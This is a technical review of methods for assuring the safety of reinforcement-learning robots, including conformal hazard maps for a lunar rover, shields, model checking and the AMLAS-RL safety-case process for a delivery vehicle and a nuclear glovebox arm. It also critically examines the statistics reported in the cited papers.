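With 19 calibration images and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the losses must add up to no more than 1. If they add up to 4 at a probability threshold of 0.5, 2 at 0.3 and 0.9 at 0.2, the rule gives 0.25, 0.15 and 0.095. Of these three thresholds, only 0.2 passes, so the rover must treat ground with a 20% hazard score as dangerous. With 99 images, the average loss could be as high as 9.1% instead of 5.3%, so more data permits a less cautious map. With fewer than nine images, no threshold can pass, so the rule marks the whole image as hazardous.

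The rover then learns to cross the image one pixel at a time, moving up, down, left or right. It observes either the marked image or a short list of features, such as its offset from the goal and its distance to the nearest marked hazard. It receives a reward of 0.95 for a step towards the goal and -1.05 for a step away from it, and reaching the goal adds 50. A step into a marked hazard in any direction gives a reward of -1.05.

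This reward discourages driving through hazards but does not forbid it. Suppose a marked crater $w$ pixels wide lies directly between the rover and the goal. Driving through it scores $-1.05w$. Going $d$ pixels sideways, past the crater and back again scores $0.95w - 0.1d$. Ignoring discounting, the detour scores higher only while $d$ is less than $20w$. That limit is generous, but a long, narrow ravine could require a longer detour, and a well-trained rover would then drive straight across the ravine even though the map had correctly marked it as a hazard.

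### Detection and driving results

The researchers tested COPPOL on DeepMoon, a dataset of lunar craters, and YTU-WaterNet, a dataset of satellite images of water. They used two forms of calibration, CRC (the rule described above) and MC-CP. MC-CP combines conformal prediction with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off to measure how much its outputs vary. In the table, "found" is the share of true hazard pixels that were marked as hazardous, and "precision" is the share of marked pixels that were truly hazardous.

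| Method | Craters: found | Craters: precision | Water: found | Water: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| U-Net with dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| COPPOL (CRC) | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| COPPOL (MC-CP) | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

MC-CP's gain on craters is more than sixfold, but from a very low base. Since CRC changes only the threshold, its fourfold gain mainly shows that the original threshold was far too high. Even the F1 score, which penalises false alarms as well as misses, nearly doubled from 15.7% to 30.4%. A U-Net with an ordinary threshold tuned to find more hazards would have been a stronger baseline. The drawback of the wider map is that about three-quarters of the ground it marks on the Moon is safe.

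The crater figures are also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. CRC picks the least cautious threshold that meets the target, so its miss rate should normally be just below $\alpha$. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to images of gut polyps with a 10% target, the average miss rate was 9.87%. COPPOL with CRC missed 57% of crater pixels and 1.3% of water pixels, but the value of $\alpha$ is not reported in the paper.

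A target of 57% can't explain both results. The plain U-Net already missed only about 5% of the water, so a target that loose would have led the rule to raise the threshold there instead of lowering it. Either the two datasets had very different targets, or calibration fell far short on the craters. Images without craters could explain part of the gap, because they count as zero loss.

In the driving tests, every method learned to reach the goal almost every time after about 40,000 training steps, but the methods differed in safety. In one lunar scene, rovers using the two uncalibrated maps spent about a third of their training time inside true hazards, compared with a fifth for CRC. Bethell and colleagues give about 0.075% for MC-CP. That would be a reduction of more than 99%, much larger than their headline figure of about 50%, so the number may be the fraction 0.075, or 7.5%. The average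 distance to the nearest crater in that scene rose from about 6 pixels to 8.

### What the guarantee covers

COPPOL guarantees that the expected share of hazard pixels missed in a new image is at most $\alpha$, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when they are all drawn at random from the same collection.

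The guarantee holds on average over images, not for each one. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a map could be perfect on nine images out of ten and miss everything in the tenth. If such misses were independent, a journey across ten images would have a 65% chance of at least one total miss. The guarantee is also measured in pixels, so a map that finds a 990-pixel crater but misses a 10-pixel one has missed only 1% of the crater pixels, even if the small crater is deep enough to trap a wheel.

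Route planning makes missed craters more dangerous, because a rover that avoids the marked craters will tend to drive where the unmarked ones are. If the map misses a crater between two others, the shortest path that looks safe may run straight through it. A low miss rate over the whole image is therefore a poor guide to the chance of driving into a hazard.

Within a single image, COPPOL's policy cannot invalidate the guarantee by changing what the robot sees, because the satellite takes the picture before the rover moves. The map therefore stays the same whatever the rover does. A rover with its own camera could have this problem, because its route would determine its views, and these might not resemble the calibration images.

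In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrate a robot's obstacle detector on whole rooms instead of single views. For each calibration room, they find how much the detector's boxes around obstacles must grow to enclose every real obstacle from every sampled position. They then choose an enlargement that is sufficient for the desired share of rooms. The resulting guarantee covers an entire run in a new room, whatever route the robot takes, if the obstacles stay still and the planner is safe when given a correct map.

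In tests with a four-legged robot and 30 arrangements of chairs, 90% of runs were safe, against a target of 85%. A version calibrated on the average view enlarged the boxes by 0.02 metres instead of 0.73, and the robot hit a chair in half of its runs. COPPOL could use the same approach by calibrating on whole journeys, but it would need many labelled journeys and would probably mark even more safe ground as hazardous.

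The guarantee also no longer holds if the new images come from a different source, such as another camera or another kind of terrain. For this case, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a looser bound, which adds to $\alpha$ the statistical distance between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's distribution. With 100 calibration images and a distance of 0.01 each, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The map could still work, but without a useful guarantee.

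Bethell and colleagues describe COPPOL as robust to distribution shift, but their test adds random noise to four distance readings that the rover receives at each step and leaves the images unchanged. The rovers with calibrated maps still stayed further from hazards. This is a useful result about noisy readings and wide safety margins, but it doesn't test the calibration. To test the calibration, they could have set the threshold on images from one part of the Moon and counted the misses on images from another.

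They leave online calibration, in which the threshold would keep adjusting during use, for future work. In related work by others, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* gives an RL robot continually updated estimates of how uncertain its predictions of pedestrians are. *CoSMO* (2026) criticises an earlier conformal mapping method for calibrating offline and using a fixed set of labels. Both criticisms also apply to COPPOL.

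### What a model of the system adds

A claim about a whole journey must also account for how the robot moves and how its mistakes build up. Two other methods that Imrie co-developed do this with a formal model.

Scarbro and colleagues' conformal shield works with a set of possible states and permits an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. For the taxiing aircraft, its model has 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. The designers must specify how each action changes the state, but they don't have to specify how a state produces a camera image, which would be much harder.

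With perfect perception, the shield provably limits the risk over a whole run. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$ (a different $\lambda$ from COPPOL's), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, provided that the aircraft starts safe and always has a permitted action. This bound can be weak. It is 96% over 30 steps when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and bringing it below 5% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0017.

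The proof no longer applies when perception is imperfect. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that the shield changes which states the aircraft visits, so the calibration images no longer match those it encounters. They propose repeatedly collecting new images with the shield on and recalibrating, but leave this and a proof that covers imperfect perception to future work.

The probability of failure over 30 steps can still be calculated by adding measured perception errors to the model. In these calculations, the shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that relied only on the network's best guess. Raising the required confidence level produced larger sets of possible states, which often left no permitted action. At 95% confidence, the aircraft completed more runs than with the ordinary shield, but at 99% and above it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

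DeepDECS uses a model to design the robot's controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that stops at waypoints while a neural network predicts whether it is about to collide with another moving machine. For each prediction, two checks test whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8 and whether small changes to the input would leave the answer the same. The software measures how often the network is right for each combination of check results, then searches for a controller that makes the robot wait more often when a prediction is less trustworthy.

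Designers using DeepDECS must supply a probabilistic model of the robot's behaviour, test data that represent its working conditions, and requirements in formal logic. They can require a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot completes its whole journey without a collision. DeepDECS produces controllers that meet this requirement in the model, and looks among them for the best trade-offs between safety and journey time. COPPOL has no comparable probability for a whole journey.

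The stronger claim depends on how well the model and the test data match real conditions. If the other machines move differently from those in the model, or the network makes more mistakes in a new warehouse, the real probability could be well below 0.9. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses the second case by measuring the network's uncertainty again after an update and building a new controller to match.

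## Building a safety case for a learned controller

Judging a robot safe enough to use takes a safety case as well as a probability from a model. The safety case must argue that the probability is low enough, that it covers the right dangers, and that the model resembles the real robot. Researchers at York developed AMLAS, a method for building such a case around a machine-learning component. They designed it with supervised learning in mind, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) applies AMLAS to an object detector for a self-driving car. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

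### From datasets to plans

Both versions have six stages. At each stage, the team uses the evidence it has gathered to fill in a template for part of the argument. After a failure, the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

| Stage | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | The same |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into limits on errors, such as missed objects | Set limits on behaviour over a sequence of actions |
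| 3. Data | Specify and collect datasets | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | Design the reward, then train and select a policy |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently | The same, with extra attention to situations likely to be unsafe |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log the model's errors | The same, but log the sequence of states around each error |

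Stage 2 changes because a single wheel command is rarely right or wrong in itself. Turning towards a pillar does no harm if the robot turns away in time. The requirements therefore apply to whole journeys, and if the policy has full control of the vehicle, they are the same as the vehicle's requirements.

Stage 3 changes most because a robot that learns by driving generates its own data, so there is no dataset to inspect beforehand. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply these standards to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated physics must match the real world, the scenes must cover the conditions of use, and the sensor readings must resemble real ones. Training must explore widely and revisit situations when necessary.

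The developers evaluate their policies with the internal test plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from them during development. Developers may train several policies and choose the one with the best test score, which will probably be slightly too high because it is partly due to luck. Testing the chosen policy in fresh trials removes that bias. After a failed verification, however, the developers know the tests, so the verification team needs new ones.

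The stages also overlap. Developers design the reward in stage 4, but the reward affects where the robot goes and therefore what data it collects, which is a stage 3 concern. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Three requirements for a delivery vehicle

Their example is the simulated two-wheeled robot with 48 range readings, now delivering goods. It starts each mission with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. It has three safety requirements:

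- **SR1:** it reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** it hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

SR2 comes from a HAZOP, a structured search for ways a system could depart from its intended behaviour. The HAZOP found that spending a total of about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. SR3 protects the people who would have to recover a damaged vehicle. A 40% failure rate would be too high for a real delivery service, but the example is meant to demonstrate the method.

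The developers planned to train a DDPG controller in Safety Gymnasium for an initial 500 episodes, with the objects in new random positions each time. The vehicle exists only in the simulator, so the example avoids the hardest part of stage 3, which is arguing that a simulator is close enough to reality.

Training also differs from the tests. A training episode can last 500 timesteps, to encourage exploration, whereas a test mission ends when the 250 units of energy run out. The policy has no energy reading, so it can't speed up when energy is low.

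The reward doesn't encourage it to hurry much either. Ignoring discounting, the rewards for reducing the distance to the goal, $D_t$, add up over a mission of $T$ timesteps to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(D_{t-1}-D_t)\,\beta = (D_0-D_T)\,\beta,$$

so only the first and last distances count. The printed formula has no bonus for arriving and no charge for time. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the vehicle has stopped 0.2 metres short of the goal. If the rest of the way takes ten timesteps through an unsafe zone, finishing the delivery earns 0.2 and costs 1.0 in penalties, so the vehicle does better by staying where it is.

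In reward hacking, the behaviour that earns the most reward is not what the designers wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. They advise verification teams to measure what the vehicle does, because a high reward doesn't rule out such behaviour.

### A pass by 0.2 percentage points

The developers ran 1,000 tests. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 targeted trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and used another 5,000 trials to build a model. The paper gives only the main figures. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes. They show roughly which true rates are compatible with each result.

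| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Hit the obstacle | Average timesteps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 1,000 | 60.2% (57–63%) | 7.56% (6–9%) | 15.94 |
| Random trials | 500 | 60.8% (56–65%) | 5.4% (4–8%) | 15.51 |
| Targeted trials | 250 | 57.6% (51–64%) | 7.6% (5–12%) | 23.48 |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% (59–62%) | 5.8% (5–6%) | 17.52 |

None of the tests establishes SR1, because every interval for reaching the goal extends below 60%. The developers treated 60.2% as a pass, but a policy with a true success rate of 58% could easily have produced it. If the observed rate stayed at 60.4%, raising the lower end of the interval to 60% would take about 57,000 trials. Training a better policy would be more sensible, since an observed rate of just over 63% would be enough with 1,000 trials.

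The evidence for SR3 is stronger, except near the obstacle, where the interval extends to 12%. (One collision figure must also contain a slip, since 7.56% of 1,000 trials is 75.6 collisions.)

In the internal tests, about 32% of missions neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, so they must have run out of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took only about 89 timesteps. Many of the vehicles that ran out were therefore probably stuck or circling rather than just slow. The reward gives no bonus for reaching the goal, which may be part of the reason.

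To check SR2, the team should count the missions that spend more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, not average the timesteps across missions. If 80% of missions spend 5 timesteps in unsafe zones and 20% spend 60, the average is 16, but one mission in five spends three times the limit. An average of 15.94 is possible even if about three-quarters of missions break the limit. An average above 20, as in the targeted trials, proves that at least one mission broke it.

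Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, and advise returning to stage 3. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence on SR1 is weak. Chance could easily explain the gap of about three percentage points between the random and targeted trials. SR1 also doesn't specify which starting positions it covers, so a vehicle could meet it on average and still do badly in one corner of the room. The increase in time spent in unsafe zones is a better reason to return to stage 3.

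Stage 6 therefore remains hypothetical. Imrie and colleagues describe how a team would test a successful policy within the whole delivery mission and record the events leading up to any crash. If the vehicle failed at this stage, the team might add a post-shield like ADVICE, but one that replaces unsafe actions with a predefined safe one.

### What model checking adds to the trials

The verification team also built a discrete-time Markov chain, which is an MDP with the policy fixed, so that only the transition probabilities remain. Each state records the mission status, the remaining energy, the distance to the obstacle and the distance to unsafe zones. The team estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials. For example, if the vehicle visited a state 200 times and crashed on the next step 6 times, that transition would get a probability of 0.03.

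PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the chance $x_s$ of reaching the goal from each state $s$ by solving

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,x_{s'}$$

with $x$ set to 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision or when the energy has run out.

The formulas for the requirements contain mistakes. The paper defines status 2 as a collision and status 3 as reaching the goal, but the formulas require status 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and status 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions and rarely reach the goal. The results use the intended meanings, so the labels were probably swapped only in print. A third formula calculates the expected time in unsafe zones before the vehicle reaches status 2. PRISM returns infinity for this kind of formula if the vehicle might never reach that status, so the reported 17.52 must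 come from a different formula, perhaps one that counts time until the mission ends.

Imrie and colleagues note that the model-checking results agree with the random trials. This agreement is little evidence that the model is good. If the transition probabilities are simple frequencies from complete trials, the chain's success rate must equal the success rate in those trials, however crude its states are. Suppose 60 of 100 vehicles go left, of which 45 reach the goal, and 40 go right, of which 15 reach it. The chain's success rate is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.6$, which matches the 60 of 100 vehicles that reached the goal. Unless the team adjusted the frequencies, the 60.4% is effectively the result of 5,000 more random trials, and the table above treats it that way.

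A chain is more useful for questions about particular situations, such as how likely a collision is from 0.3 metres away. But the simplified states in this example can hide a high risk of collision, because they leave out the vehicle's heading, its speed and its distance from the goal. If half the vehicles in a state are driving towards the obstacle and have a 20% chance of hitting it, while the others are driving away and have no chance of hitting it, the chain gives them all a 10% chance. Imrie and colleagues advise teams to check that a simplified model still captures what matters. The researchers could have checked this chain by comparing its predictions from particular states with new trials.

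### Ranges instead of single estimates

The chain also treats each estimated probability as exact. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, including Imrie, replace uncertain estimates with ranges in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023). Their example is a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. They model it with a continuous-time Markov chain, which has rates of events per unit of time instead of probabilities per step.

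For a regular event such as a failed cleaning attempt, they combine a prior estimate $\lambda_0$ with the robot's own record. If the prior estimate counts as much as $t_0$ minutes of observation, and the robot then has $n$ failures in $t$ minutes, the new estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0+n}{t_0+t}.$$

Experts may disagree about $\lambda_0$ and $t_0$, so the method accepts a range for each and calculates the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose they expect 0.01 to 0.03 failures per minute, this expectation is given the same weight as 10 to 20 minutes of observation, and the robot then fails twice in 40 minutes. The new estimate is between 0.037 and 0.046 failures per minute.

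Catastrophic damage is harder to estimate because it may never have happened. For such events, the method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 per hour. After 100 hours without damage, the highest estimate under any prior distribution compatible with that belief is about 0.0014 per hour. More hours without damage bring this estimate down towards 0.001 but never below it, because the belief allows the true rate to be arbitrarily close to 0.001.

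A model checker turns these ranges into ranges for the whole mission, and the robot updates its plan after each cleaning attempt. The risk of catastrophic damage must stay within 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed the energy left. In one simulated run, all eight possible plans met these limits when the robot first tried to clean the third chain. Seven met them after one failed attempt, and five after two. The robot chose the plan that would clean the most chains, and its third attempt succeeded.

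For the delivery vehicle, ranges would at least stop a team from treating 60.4% as a clear pass. But Zhao and colleagues' ranges reflect uncertainty about prior beliefs and do not fully account for chance in a small sample. In the example with two failures in 40 minutes, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.006 to 0.18, far wider than their range of 0.037 to 0.046. Zhao and colleagues prefer their approach to confidence intervals because it can use prior knowledge. For a new policy with 5,000 simulated trials and little relevant prior knowledge, confidence intervals seem the better choice.

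### A robotic arm for nuclear gloveboxes

In AID, Hawkins, Imrie, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi applied AMLAS to a physical machine. The project investigated how an RL-controlled arm could safely do decommissioning work inside gloveboxes, which are sealed enclosures where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Imrie and Stefanakos write that the team built a test version with a UR16e industrial arm, a two-finger gripper and a 3D camera on each side. The team 3D-printed imitation fuel pellets and put up a makeshift glass wall to create visual problems for the cameras. It also reproduced the setup in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, for training.

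Two hazard analyses came first. A Functional Failure Analysis went through the system's functions and considered how each could fail and how serious the result would be. The other analysis, SHARD, looked for hazards in the software, especially the RL controller. An illustrative row, which is not from the project's own tables, might read:

| Function | Failure | Consequence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
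| Sort an object into the right container | The system mistakes a fuel pellet for ordinary waste | Radioactive material leaves with the ordinary waste | Classify and place objects correctly |

The project's requirements include classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely, completing tasks reliably and keeping the glovebox intact. The analyses assume that objects are disentangled before the arm handles them, which removes a difficult part of the job. They also assume that no human will correct the arm's mistakes, which makes the requirements on the system stricter.

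Imrie and Stefanakos report no success or failure rates for the arm, and no quantitative results seem to have appeared since. White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Imrie, Calum Corrie"* contained no AID results in February 2026, but the list is incomplete and also omits the AMLAS-RL paper. In that paper, the team announced a physical version of the delivery vehicle, possibly using a Husky robot, which would be trained in simulation before real-world use. The University of York's July 2026 interview with Imrie mentions neither this demonstrator nor AID, and there is no public sign that the team has completed the demonstrator.

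In June 2025, Imrie presented AID at a Nuclear Decommissioning Authority forum, where an audience member asked about destructive testing, which deliberately examines how a system fails. According to Imrie and Stefanakos, he replied that he finds such tests invaluable because their data help to build rigorous assurance arguments. Their article adds that too little testing could cost more in the long run if a large investment produces little return. The delivery vehicle's targeted trials were a mild form of destructive testing, and they led to the design being revised.

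### Finding the failures to test for

Under AMLAS-RL, the verification team must look for unsafe situations but relies mostly on its own judgement about how to search. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed procedure in *RL-STPA*. They divide a mission into phases, list ways the controller's actions could be unsafe in each, and test the policy under increasingly difficult conditions. In a simulation, a drone avoided a tree in every trial without wind, but its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

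Senczyszyn and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, in conditions close to those of its training. The 95% success rate appears to come from 19 successes in 20 flights, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 76%. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The researchers added wind to the training but did not report whether it helped, and they acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every way the drone can fail. The method's list of unsafe actions would still give an AMLAS-RL verification team a good starting point.

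Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use 17 questions to expose gaps in a design. They chose questions because a traditional safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe, which can encourage its writers to look for confirmation. Three specialists who had helped to refine the questions tried them on their own drone and ground-vehicle projects. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, one admitted to not having a complete answer. Finding such a gap early is useful, but the method includes no tests to check whether a "yes" is true.

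In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) focus more on systems that keep learning after deployment. They argue that such a system must be operating safely, changing its behaviour safely, or in or moving to a fail-safe state with limited functions. They leave the evidence for these claims to future work, whereas AMLAS-RL specifies what evidence to collect at each stage. But their argument includes a fail-safe state, which the delivery example lacks. About a third of the vehicles in that example run out of energy, possibly inside an unsafe zone.
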